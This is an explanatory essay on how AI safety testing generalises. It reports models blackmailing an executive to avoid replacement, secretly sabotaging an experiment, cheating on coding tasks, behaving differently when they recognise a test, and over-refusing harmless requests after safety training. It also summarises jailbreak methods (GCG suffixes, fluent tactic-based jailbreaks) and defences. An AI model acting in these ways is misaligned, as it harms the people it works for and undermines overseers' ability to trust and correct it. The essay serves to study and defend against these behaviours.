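*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) includes a small test of this. The researchers attacked several models with GCG, the gradient-based search for suffixes, and with two methods that write fluent jailbreaks. The GCG prompts had perplexities in the thousands, compared with about 9 for the fluent ones. These are the attack success rates for three open models:

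| Model | GCG | PAIR (fluent) | WildTeaming (fluent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 89.9% | 94.3% | 93.1% |
| Mistral | 85.5% | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| Tulu 2 | 51.6% | 95.0% | 96.9% |

A tester who used only GCG would have concluded that Tulu 2 was much safer than the other two models, but the fluent attacks succeeded nearly every time on all three. With success rates that high, the fluent attacks couldn't have revealed a modest difference between the models.

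A larger comparison, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and found that no attack worked well on every model and no model held up well against every attack. A low success rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence about the others. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two attacks with the same success rate may exploit different weaknesses and so need different defences.

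### Training on strings

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether training a model against GCG strings helps it resist fluent attacks. Their defence, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 GCG attacks. At each training step, it picks eight, improves them against the current version of the model, and trains the model to refuse them. It regularly replaces a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

After 500 steps, GCG succeeded against the model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two Llama 2 models that were among the most robust then available. The model also resisted every other attack better than a similar model without the training. But the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and the similar method TAP, which both write fluent prompts. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack.

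Protection seems to carry over more easily from some strings to others. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained five open models on GCG suffixes of various lengths. The success of later attacks tended to rise with the ratio

√(length of the attacker's suffix) / (length of the training suffixes)

An attacker who makes a suffix four times as long therefore only doubles this ratio. Training on suffixes of 20 tokens reduced the success of suffixes up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every experiment. This reduces the compute needed to train on strings, but it doesn't show that such training helps with messages people write.

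### Training on tactics from real users

The main purpose of *WildTeaming at Scale* was to build better training data. The researchers took 16,850 jailbreak prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in each. They found about 5,700 distinct tactics, such as putting a content warning before the harmful part or disguising a request as a joke. Language models then rewrote plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics.

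The researchers gave copies of a small Llama 2 model the same general training but different safety data. Each safety set also included harmless requests so the copies wouldn't learn to refuse everything. The table shows how often each copy gave a harmful answer. The forum jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection.

| Safety training | Plain requests | New jailbreaks made by the same method | Forum jailbreaks |
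|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Jailbreaks only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |

Training on jailbreaks and training on plain requests each gave some protection against the other kind of input, but neither could replace the other. Training on jailbreaks alone eliminated about two thirds of the failures on plain requests, while training on plain requests alone eliminated only about a fifth of the failures on the new jailbreaks and a third of those on forum jailbreaks.

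The 2.5% figure makes the jailbreak training look better than it is because the same method produced the training and test prompts. The forum jailbreaks are a fairer test, and the same copy failed on 16% of them.

The training prompts weren't entirely natural either. They combined a realistic number of tactics, since jailbreaks from real users contained about six each, but mixing tactics at random can produce a message that nobody would write. One harmless prompt tells the model that it is separate from "the initial AI system", then asks in coded language why "southpaws" face "handedness bias".

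### When a fix is only a refusal

The training data had to include harmless requests to keep the model from refusing harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The model refused 54.4% of these prompts when it was trained only on harmful plain requests and jailbreaks, and 1.6% when harmless requests were included.

A defence can seem to work against unfamiliar attacks when the model is just refusing too much. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained several defences on the same 120 prompts. Half were harmless, and the rest were split equally between plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG attacks. It then tested the defences on nine kinds of attack, six of which weren't in the training data.

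On one small open model, OpenChat-3.5, ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples) raised the share of attacks rejected from 43% to 99.6%, but it also cut the share of 500 ordinary instructions accepted from 99.4% to 10.8%. The researchers' own defence, which adjusts the strength of selected parts of the model without changing its weights, rejected 97% of attacks and still accepted 97% of ordinary instructions. Protection can evidently carry over to new attacks without making a model reject most ordinary instructions, but we can't tell from this result how much of the protection came from the GCG prompts in the mix.

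*CHASE* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Its attacker learned through reinforcement learning to rewrite harmful requests without templates, and training a model against this attacker protected it more broadly than training against fixed templates. But the trained model also refused too many harmless requests involving fiction, role-play and games, which many jailbreaks use as disguises.

Mazeika and colleagues tested R2D2 on many attacks besides those used in training, and reported where it helped less. *CHASE* unfairly lists R2D2 as an example when it says that earlier adversarial training usually used the same family of attacks for training and testing.

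### Ordinary questions about a refused topic

One might expect safety training to carry over most easily from a harmful question to another natural question about the same thing. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, using 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark.

They had a model without safety training write harmful answers to each request. They then gave those answers to GPT-4o and asked it for questions that would produce them, which yielded about 1,000 questions per request. They didn't tell GPT-4o to write jailbreaks, and they didn't use the target model's replies to improve the questions.

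GPT-4o refused all 100 of the original requests, but for 89 of them it gave a harmful answer to at least one of the 1,000 related questions. Simple paraphrases of the original request succeeded for 67. In the talk *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli describes a popular model that refused to explain how to write a deceptive email to get someone's banking details but began to answer when asked what steps are commonly involved in doing this.

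The 89% figure counts a request as a success if any of the 1,000 questions on its topic worked. The average success rate for a single question was only about 3.6%, or 36 in 1,000. Counting any success also makes the result sensitive to mistakes by the automated judge. A stricter count, which requires at least ten questions to work, is more convincing, and 68 of the 100 requests met it.

Some defences did much better against existing jailbreaks than against these questions. The table shows success rates against GPT-3.5. One defence deletes words that aren't in a dictionary, another replaces words with synonyms, and SmoothLLM makes random changes to the prompt and checks whether the attack still works.

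| Attack | No defence | Dictionary words only | Synonyms | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 47% | 9% | 15% | 0% |
| Random search with a written template | 93% | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| PAIR | 71% | 18% | 21% | 5% |
| Natural questions | 95% | 88% | 84% | 82% |

The defences also worked well against PAIR, whose prompts are fluent, so gibberish can't be the only weakness they exploit. Many jailbreaks stop working after small changes in wording, while the natural questions are less fragile. There were also about 1,000 natural questions per topic, so most could fail without changing the success rate much. Even so, a developer who tested these defences only on existing jailbreaks would have greatly overestimated how well they worked against natural questions.

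These questions are worded naturally, but they aren't necessarily typical of what users send. GPT-4o had seen a harmful answer when it wrote each question, so details from that answer could end up in the question. The topics also came from a list of harmful requests. Addepalli says that existing tests relate more to misuse than to mistakes that affect ordinary users, but someone who asks how to write a phishing email is at least close to misuse. The study shows that refusals depend too much on wording, but it doesn't measure how often a model harms people who ask ordinary questions, such as ones about their diet.

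### From one message to a conversation

Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that defences against single-message jailbreaks don't carry over to longer conversations. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) supports this with tests of two small models that take both images and text. After training on single messages, the models had safety scores of about 73 on single-message tests, but 27 and 24 in conversations.

Part of that drop may be due to a harder test. To measure how much protection carried over, we would also need the same models' scores in conversations before the safety training. If they had scored 5, a score of 27 would be a sizeable improvement.

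Protection seems to carry over better from conversations to single messages than the reverse, which makes sense because a single message is a very short conversation. *SaFeR-Steer*'s conversation-based training also improved safety on single messages. *TRACE* (August 2026), a paper on training models to follow how a conversation develops, reports that its model also held up against a strong attacker limited to one message.

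The difference between single-message and conversational attacks may be smaller than it looks. *TRACE* (2026), an unrelated October paper with the same short name, cites evidence that attackers can get much of the benefit of a long conversation by trying different versions of a single message. Conversations may work better partly because they give an attacker more attempts, so a fair comparison should allow the same number of attempts for both.

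### Two rankings that nearly match

The best evidence that we can learn something about ordinary use from artificial tests comes from a comparison of whole models. Sheahan and Carroll had each of 15 models write the last reply in 10,000 WildChat conversations. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained misaligned behaviour, without a fixed list of what to look for. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the resulting ranking of models with published scores from Anthropic's tool Petri.

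Eleven models appeared in both rankings, in almost the same order. The rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 means exactly the same order, and the two methods agreed on 53 of the 55 pairs of models. If there were no ties, one model was two places higher in one ranking than in the other, and the two models it passed each shifted by one place.

This is surprising because Petri's scenarios are meant to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception and resisting oversight, while most of the WildChat conversations are short and ordinary.

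Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the match and don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe or unsafe behaviour that also affects serious situations. Or common faults, such as made-up facts or agreeing to too much, may largely determine Petri's overall scores. In that case, both tests would mostly measure general quality, and we could infer little from the match about rare, serious failures.

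The second explanation seems at least as likely, given the evidence from image classifiers. Ordinary models' accuracy on the standard test predicted their accuracy on fresh photos almost perfectly. After Taori and colleagues controlled for standard accuracy, robustness to adversarial changes predicted almost nothing more about accuracy on fresh photos. Two rankings of chatbots could likewise match because some models are better at everything. Scores on both tests also followed a similar trend over time, so release date alone could explain part of the match.

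The choice of judge could also bias the ranking, since an OpenAI model might favour other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the WildChat ranking with OpenAI's o3 as the judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one particular judge, but o3 could share the same bias, so a judge from another company would be a better check. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a separate study of five kinds of attack on seven open models, found that the ranking of models did depend on how the researchers measured success.

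WildChat results matched real use less closely than they matched Petri results. For each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models by their failure rates on WildChat and in real traffic, and the average rank correlation was 0.57. Close agreement was harder to achieve in this comparison because it covered so few models, all from one company, and looked at each kind of failure separately. But a developer deciding what to fix needs to know about particular failures, which a model's overall rank doesn't reveal.

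Petri's conversations are also invented but fluent, so this result doesn't tell us whether failures on optimised strings predict anything about ordinary use.

### How much a strange failure tells us

If an optimised string gets a harmful answer from a model, that is good evidence that safety training hasn't removed the model's ability to give the answer, but weak evidence that users will get it. Resistance to such strings is also weak evidence that the model will resist a fluent request. A failure on a fluent jailbreak built from real users' tactics is better evidence about misuse, because training on such jailbreaks also helped with plain requests and with jailbreaks from forums.

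There is hardly any evidence on whether these failures and fixes carry over to cases where a model harms someone who isn't attacking it. The experiments on training chatbots mostly measured whether models refused harmful requests. The man who asked about salt needed a correct answer, and it isn't obvious that any amount of training to refuse unnatural strings would have produced one.

An experiment could measure how well fixes carry over. A company would train three copies of one model on the same number of examples, using optimised strings for the first, fluent jailbreaks for the second, and failures from real conversations for the third. A fourth copy would get the same amount of training without any of these. Testers would then attack every copy with methods adapted to it, replay the same random sample of real conversations with each, and check how often each refuses harmless requests.

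If the untreated copy fails in one conversation in 10,000 and training on strings halves that rate, testers would need to replay about 470,000 conversations per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI's replay study used 1.3 million conversations, so a large company could run a large enough replay for fairly common failures.

To learn whether failures on unnatural strings predict natural failures, researchers would need to compare many models, as Taori and colleagues did. For each model, researchers would measure how often it fails on these strings and in real conversations, then subtract the failure rates predicted by its general ability and release date. They would then check whether the remaining differences are related across models. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment.

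## What goes wrong when a model can tell it is being tested?

Even a test of the right behaviour can give the wrong answer if the model treats the test differently from real use. Suppose a company tests whether an AI agent would leak confidential files. If the agent can tell that the files are fake, the company learns only how the agent handles fake files. Researchers call recognising a test in this way "evaluation awareness".

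Suppose an agent leaks files 10% of the time when it takes a situation for real and 1% of the time when it takes it for a test. If it recognises 99% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 10% = 1.09%

If the agent also mistakes 5% of real situations for tests, its rate in real use will be

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%

Running more tests would make the 1.09% more precise without bringing it any closer to 9.55%.

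A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

### Three measures

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested in three ways whether replaying real conversations makes evaluation awareness rarer. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in every case.

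They measured detection by giving each finished conversation to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether it came from real use or an evaluation. They measured stated awareness by having a monitor search the model's chain of thought for explicit reasoning that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The broadest measure, metagaming, covers any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might like or whether the model would get caught.

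| Conversations | Detected as a test when asked | Stated awareness | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (public maths contest) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
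| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The detector's chain of thought suggests that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. It detected the private tests almost as often as the public ones, so it can't have relied only on memorizing published questions. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

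A model can recognise a test without reasoning about being tested. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every AIME conversation as a test but reasoned about oversight in only 1.46% of them. Unless the model deliberately underperforms, recognising the test also distorts a maths score less than a safety score, because the problem is equally hard either way.

Replay came close to real use on detection but less close on stated awareness, where the percentages correspond to about 21 replayed conversations and 54 real ones out of roughly 300,000 each. The near-perfect detection rates don't apply to every traditional test, as OpenAI notes that many of its own come from real traffic and don't have this problem.

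### Results for other models

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on 746 conversations, some from evaluations and some from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a conversation, such as whether it was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. The conversation's score was the share of answers that indicated a test.

Li and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the chance that a random test conversation scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues also say that an earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025) found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks.

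For a yes-or-no classification, AUROC is the average of the share of tests caught and the share of real conversations correctly identified as real. Williams and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 therefore correspond to an AUROC of at least 0.97. The studies used different conversations, so the gap needn't mean that GPT-5.2 is better at recognizing tests than the other models.

The choice of questions also affects the score. Questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another, so a low score may mean only that the testers asked the wrong questions. Even with good questions, the method assumes that the model answers honestly.

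Li and colleagues also found a possible weakness in replay. Models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by any of the five other models tested. Differences between model families remained even after the researchers regenerated up to nine of the last messages. Williams and colleagues measured the 5.12% by replaying GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, but in a real forecast the new model would be replayed on an older model's conversations, which it might find easier or harder to tell from real use.

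Researchers with access to a model's weights can check whether it distinguishes tests from real use without asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting evaluations. These results don't show that the models behave differently in tests, because a probe can find a distinction that has no effect on a model's behavior.

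### The blackmail scenario

The best-known evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Anthropic gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In the main experiment, the model was instructed to serve American interests. It then read that the company was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle was about to replace the model with one that had the opposite goals, and that Kyle was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle 96% of the time, GPT-4o 15% of the time, and Llama 4 Maverick never.

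In another version, Anthropic told Claude to decide before acting whether the situation was a test. Claude blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was a test. Because Claude reached its own conclusion in each run, the runs in which it believed the story may also have differed in other ways, which could explain part of the gap.

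A later experiment directly changed a model's awareness of being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed in the original scenario, but did so about 7% of the time when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in an evaluation. Editing a model's internal activity can have side effects, but this is still better evidence that recognizing the test had been lowering the blackmail rate.

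Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model's outputs so often identified them as tests (system card, quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalized evaluation awareness significantly more often than earlier models. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes significant rates of evaluation awareness that is "not always verbalized", so a monitor that reads only the chain of thought will miss some cases.

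Recognizing a test doesn't reliably make a model behave better. Lynch and colleagues staged a scenario in which a research agent objects to an experiment it has to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it suggested that this might be a test, and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, we can't tell whether its suspicion made any difference.

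### Making audits more realistic

Much of this work uses Petri, the Anthropic tool whose ranking of models nearly matched one based on WildChat. In a Petri audit, one model (the auditor) plays the users and simulates the surroundings, including the results of any commands the target model runs. Another model then scores the conversation. The auditor often includes implausible details that reveal the conversation is a test.

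Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two remedies. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and sends it back for rewriting if it is too implausible. The researchers also rewrote the scenario instructions, adding concrete names and background and making the opportunities to misbehave less obvious. Together, the changes cut stated awareness of being tested in Claude models by a median of 47.3%.

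The rate of misbehaviour stayed about the same for most models. Several took less drastic action on their own initiative, apparently because some of them missed or ignored the better-hidden opportunities. A more realistic test can therefore produce a lower score even when the model is no safer.

Some clues that a scenario is a test come from the surroundings, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results, and testers can remove these. Others come from the task itself. A blackmail scenario needs a secret and someone to threaten, and a model may find that combination suspicious even if the emails are realistic.

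In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how much more realistic audits become when the auditor is given real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tool descriptions and code. A judge saw an audit next to a real coding session and had to pick the real one. It picked the audit 4.6% of the time without these resources and 32.8% of the time with them. A judge that couldn't tell the two apart would pick the audit 50% of the time.

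These audits gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a programming task that it could complete only by cheating. How often it cheated didn't change significantly when the surroundings were more realistic. That could mean that recognising a test has little effect on whether it cheats, or that the audits were still too easy to recognise. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is at least 99% sure whether or not it is being tested.

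Adding real resources helped much less in a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown. With real resources alone, the audits almost never fooled the judge. Rewriting the scenario instead raised the rate to 15.0%, and doing both raised it only to 19.3%.

Even when both conversations in a pair were real, the judge tended to pick harmful requests from WildChat as the tests. A shutdown audit therefore needs to make the model only about as suspicious as a real shutdown would, so it doesn't have to look like an ordinary coding session. But testers have few real shutdowns to compare it with.

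The latest version of Petri, 3.0, has an add-on called Dish, which tests a model using its real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it. In coding audits, Dish made the conversations harder to tell from real ones but barely changed scores for concerning behaviour.

In another technique, the auditor drafts a message, asks the target how realistic it is, and revises it. This slightly raised concerning behaviour in two Claude models and slightly lowered it in GPT-5.5. It also depends on the target's honesty, since a dishonest model could give bad advice that keeps future tests easy to recognise.

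### What can a staged scenario show?

Some critics think that scenarios like the blackmail one would be misleading even if no model recognised them as tests. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

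Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that the blackmail scenario prompts the model towards blackmail in a similar way. Anthropic's emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The critics accept that the experiment shows models can produce harmful behaviour, but say it reveals little about how inclined models are to do so or how often it would happen in the real world.

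They also question whether some of this behaviour is scheming. A model with two conflicting goals may simply waver between them. To test this, they suggest keeping the conflict but replacing the menacing story with a harmless one. For example, researchers could instruct a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If it wavers just as often, the alarming result may come more from the story than from any desire to survive.

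Anthropic agrees with much of this. It says it deliberately closed off the other options to compare models on a single kind of misbehaviour, and that the exact scenarios are unlikely to occur. It knew of no such blackmail in real use. It also ran a control without a threat of replacement or a conflict over goals, and none of the models misbehaved. The control shows that the threat and the conflict mattered, but not whether the models were pursuing a goal or continuing a story in the direction it seemed to be heading.

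Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't predict how he behaves off stage. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a model's character from one scenario. It is less reassuring when the model can send real email, because a threat sent as part of a role would still reach a real person.

Lynch and colleagues present their newer scenarios as early warnings that developers can study before giving agents more authority. They also cite a real incident in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains a software library, to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected from it. The incident makes it harder to dismiss coercion by agents as an artefact of staged tests, but one case doesn't show how often it happens.

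The researchers adjusted each scenario until some model failed, so a model with a low failure rate might still fail in a different version. Gemini committed sabotage in 11 of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 34% to 74%, and that range applies only to repeated runs of the same scenario.

If the model believes a staged scenario is real, the result can help estimate how often it resorts to blackmail in such a situation, but not how often the situation arises. If an agent handles a billion tasks and ten of them put it in a position like the one in Anthropic's scenario, a 96% blackmail rate means about ten attempts. If a million of them do, the same rate means 960,000 attempts.

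The word "awareness" is also disputed. Summerfield and colleagues object to Needham and colleagues' claim that models "know" when they are being evaluated, because the models only classified transcripts. They point out that an image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The same objection applies to the detection figures for GPT-5.2, which came from a separate copy that read the conversations afterwards. It applies less to stated awareness, where the model reasons about its own situation. But testers mainly need to know whether a model behaves differently in tests, which it could do without knowing anything in the human sense.

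### When recognition matters less

If a model can tell it is being tested, that undermines claims about how it tends to behave, but it matters much less when the danger is the text the model produces. If a harmful request with a nonsense suffix gets the model to give working instructions for making a nerve agent, an attacker can use them whether or not the model suspected a test. The input doesn't have to look natural either, as long as an attacker can find it and send it.

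We would learn much less if the same string made an email agent threaten an executive. An attacker who could plant the string in the agent's inbox might cause real harm, but we still wouldn't know whether the agent would ever make such a threat unprompted.

Refusals in a test need more cautious interpretation than successful attacks. A model may refuse because it recognises the test, and then comply when a real attacker asks. It may also comply because it thinks a request is only a test, but attackers can exploit that by making their requests look like tests. Hackers did something similar when they told Gemini that they were playing in a security contest.

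Testers also have to check that any harmful instructions the model gives would work, because a model that suspects a test could give a convincing recipe with a crucial step wrong.

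## Which failures should be fixed first?

Testing usually finds more failures than a developer can fix before a release. The developer can rank them by expected harm, the damage each kind of failure is likely to do in a given period. Accidents and attacks need separate formulas because attackers, unlike ordinary users, choose their messages to make a model fail.

### A simple model of harm

For ordinary use, the expected harm is

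number of requests × failure rate × severity

For attackers, it is

number of attackers × chance of success within their budget × added harm

An attacker's budget covers money, time, skill and the number of attempts they can make before the company bans them. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others, someone who can make 50 attempts will succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Added harm is the damage an attacker does with the model's help, minus the damage they could have done with a library, a search engine or another model.

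The table uses invented numbers for a hypothetical chatbot that receives a billion messages a day. A severity of 1 is the harm from one typical bad reply to an ordinary user. To keep the sums simple, each attacker makes only one attempt.

| Source of harm | Number per day | Failure or success rate | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 1 billion | 5 in 100,000 | 1 | 50,000 |
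| Copied jailbreaks | 1 million | 2% | 3 | 60,000 |
| Optimised attacks | 10 | 50% | 100,000 | 500,000 |

The optimised attacks produce five harmful replies a day, compared with 50,000 from ordinary requests, but they account for most of the expected harm. A developer who ranked failures by frequency would put these last. Wang and colleagues similarly say that one set of instructions for a bioweapon may be more serious than a hundred minor policy violations.

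Suppose the ten attackers could get nearly the same help from an open model, so the chatbot adds only a hundredth as much harm. The severity falls to 1,000 and the expected harm to 5,000, far below the other two, even though the attack strings look as strange as before and work just as often. Neither formula includes how natural an input looks, because that matters only as a clue to how many people will send it.

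Nobody can measure a severity of 100,000 precisely, but a developer may not need to. With five successes a day, optimised attacks become a higher priority than copied jailbreaks once the severity passes 12,000. A weapons expert who can't say whether the severity is 50,000 or 500,000 may still be confident that it is above 12,000.

The number of attackers is harder to estimate, because published estimates of jailbreak frequency measure different things. Nobody outside the companies knows how many optimised attacks a large chatbot receives each day, or whether it receives any.

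Discounting a failure because attackers could get the same help elsewhere can also leave harmful weaknesses unfixed. If two chatbots have the same weakness, each company can correctly say that fixing its own would achieve little because attackers would use the other, even though fixing both might prevent a great deal of harm. The discount makes more sense for information that is permanently public, such as the contents of a textbook, than for a weakness that a competitor could fix next month.

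Average severity can mislead for ordinary use too. Suppose 500 of the 50,000 bad replies go to people in a mental-health crisis and do 200 times the usual harm. Those 500 replies do as much harm as 100,000 ordinary bad replies, twice the original total for all ordinary requests. Severity also depends on the product. Wang and colleagues point out that a tool for novelists might reasonably allow content that a maths tutor for children should not.

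### When attackers change methods

The table treats the number of each kind of attack as constant, but fixing a failure can change how many of each kind people send. Suppose the developer blocks every copied jailbreak. Most of the million people who would have sent one give up, some rewrite the text by hand, and a few run a search program. These numbers are also invented.

| Response to the block | People | Success rate | Severity | Expected harm |
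|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 900,000 | None | 3 | 0 |
| Rewrite by hand | 99,900 | 5% | 3 | 14,985 |
| Use a search program | 100 | 50% | 3 | 150 |

The block seemed to remove 60,000 units of harm, but it really removed about 45,000. That is still a large gain.

The gain could disappear if even one of those million people wanted something far more dangerous. A person seeking help with a severity of 100,000 adds 2,000 to the expected harm when using a copied jailbreak that works 2% of the time. If the block pushes that person to a search program that works half the time, they add 50,000. The total would rise from about 62,000 before the block to about 65,000 after it.

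This is probably too pessimistic. Someone with a serious plan already has a good reason to look for a better jailbreak if the one they copied fails 49 times out of 50. The block also makes such people easier to find, because the company's investigators have 100,000 suspicious messages a day to examine instead of a million.

Even so, a developer should test what attackers are likely to try next before counting the benefit of a fix. Some attackers may need only a new cover story to get around it, like the hacking group that Gemini refused.

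### How software testers faced the same choice

Engineers who test conventional software have argued about this for decades. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, recommended starting with an operational profile, a numerical description of how people will use a system. Testers then divide their effort according to use, so that if they run out of time, the most-used operations will have had the most testing. In a sample profile for a telephone system (Musa, 1999), the probability is 0.18 for answered voice calls to people without pagers, 0.17 for unanswered ones, and 0.15 for faxes.

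Edward Adams's older study of nine large IBM products supports this approach. About a third of the faults it covered would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calculates that fixing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

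On a large service, though, even a 5,000-year fault matters. If a million customers run the program all year, that fault will cause about 200 failures. The five-year fault will cause about 200,000 and still deserves attention first, unless the rarer failures are each more than a thousand times as harmful.

Musa also considered severity. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology credit him with a table of acceptable failure rates. A failure that costs $1 may happen once an hour, and one that costs $1,000 once every six weeks. A failure that kills one or two people, at a cost of around $1 million, may happen once every 114 years, and one that kills hundreds, at a cost of over $1 billion, once every 114,000 years. In each case, cost multiplied by frequency is about a dollar an hour, so the table applies the same logic as the expected-harm formula.

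### Hunting for bugs or sampling real use

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) report that a method called Cleanroom relied on testing by real use and largely dispensed with hunting for bugs, which profoundly disturbed experienced developers of flight-control software. Frankl and colleagues used probability theory to work out when each approach is better.

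In operational testing, testers draw inputs at random from the operational profile and wait for failures. In debug testing, they choose inputs they think are likely to cause failures. Earlier researchers had mostly compared methods by the chance of finding at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues instead compared how often the program would fail in use after the testers had fixed everything they found.

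The simplest case is a program with one bug. Let q be the chance that an input from real use triggers it, and d the chance that a debug test does. After T tests, the expected failure rate is

q(1 − q)^T with operational testing

q(1 − d)^T with debug testing

Debug testing is therefore better when d is greater than q. If each debug test takes ten times the resources, testers can run only a tenth as many, so each one must be more than about ten times as likely to trigger the bug for debug testing to remain better.

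When a program has several bugs, a testing method that nearly always finds at least one can still miss the target failure rate. In one of the paper's examples, a big bug affects one input in 100 and five small bugs each affect one in 1,000, so the program fails 1.5% of the time. The testers want to reduce this to 1%, which means finding either the big bug or all five small ones. They have six tests. The bug hunters aim one test at each bug, but their test for the big one has only a 1% chance of triggering it.

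| Method | Finds at least one bug | Reaches the target | Average failure rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 8.7% | 5.8% | 1.44% |
| Debug testing, 50% chance of hitting each small bug | 96.9% | 4.1% | 1.24% |
| Debug testing, 70% chance of hitting each small bug | 99.8% | 17.6% | 1.14% |

The bug hunters with a 50% chance of finding each small bug almost always find something, but they reach the target less often than testers who sample real use. They leave a slightly better program on average, so which method is better depends on whether we measure the average result or the chance of reaching the target. A red team that reports a jailbreak in 97% of its campaigns could likewise be finding small problems and missing a big one.

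When failures are too rare to appear in a sample of real use, debug testing may be the only practical way to find them. But Frankl and colleagues stress that it can't show how reliable the program has become, since the testers may have looked in the wrong places. They also mention preliminary results suggesting that debug testing's effectiveness varies more from program to program, so it could do better on average and still be more likely to leave a program unacceptably unreliable.

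### Where the comparison with software fails

Attackers are the main difficulty in deciding which failures to fix first. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) complain that testers of image classifiers waste their budget on failures that users will rarely encounter. However, a footnote limits their method to accidental changes, because attackers' behaviour is hard to model as a probability distribution. Their complaint is therefore a weak objection to a red team looking for deliberate misuse.

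Telephone systems had this problem too. In the 1960s and 1970s, hobbyists known as phone phreaks made free calls by playing tones the network used for its own signals. An operational profile based on ordinary customers would have given those tones a probability close to zero.

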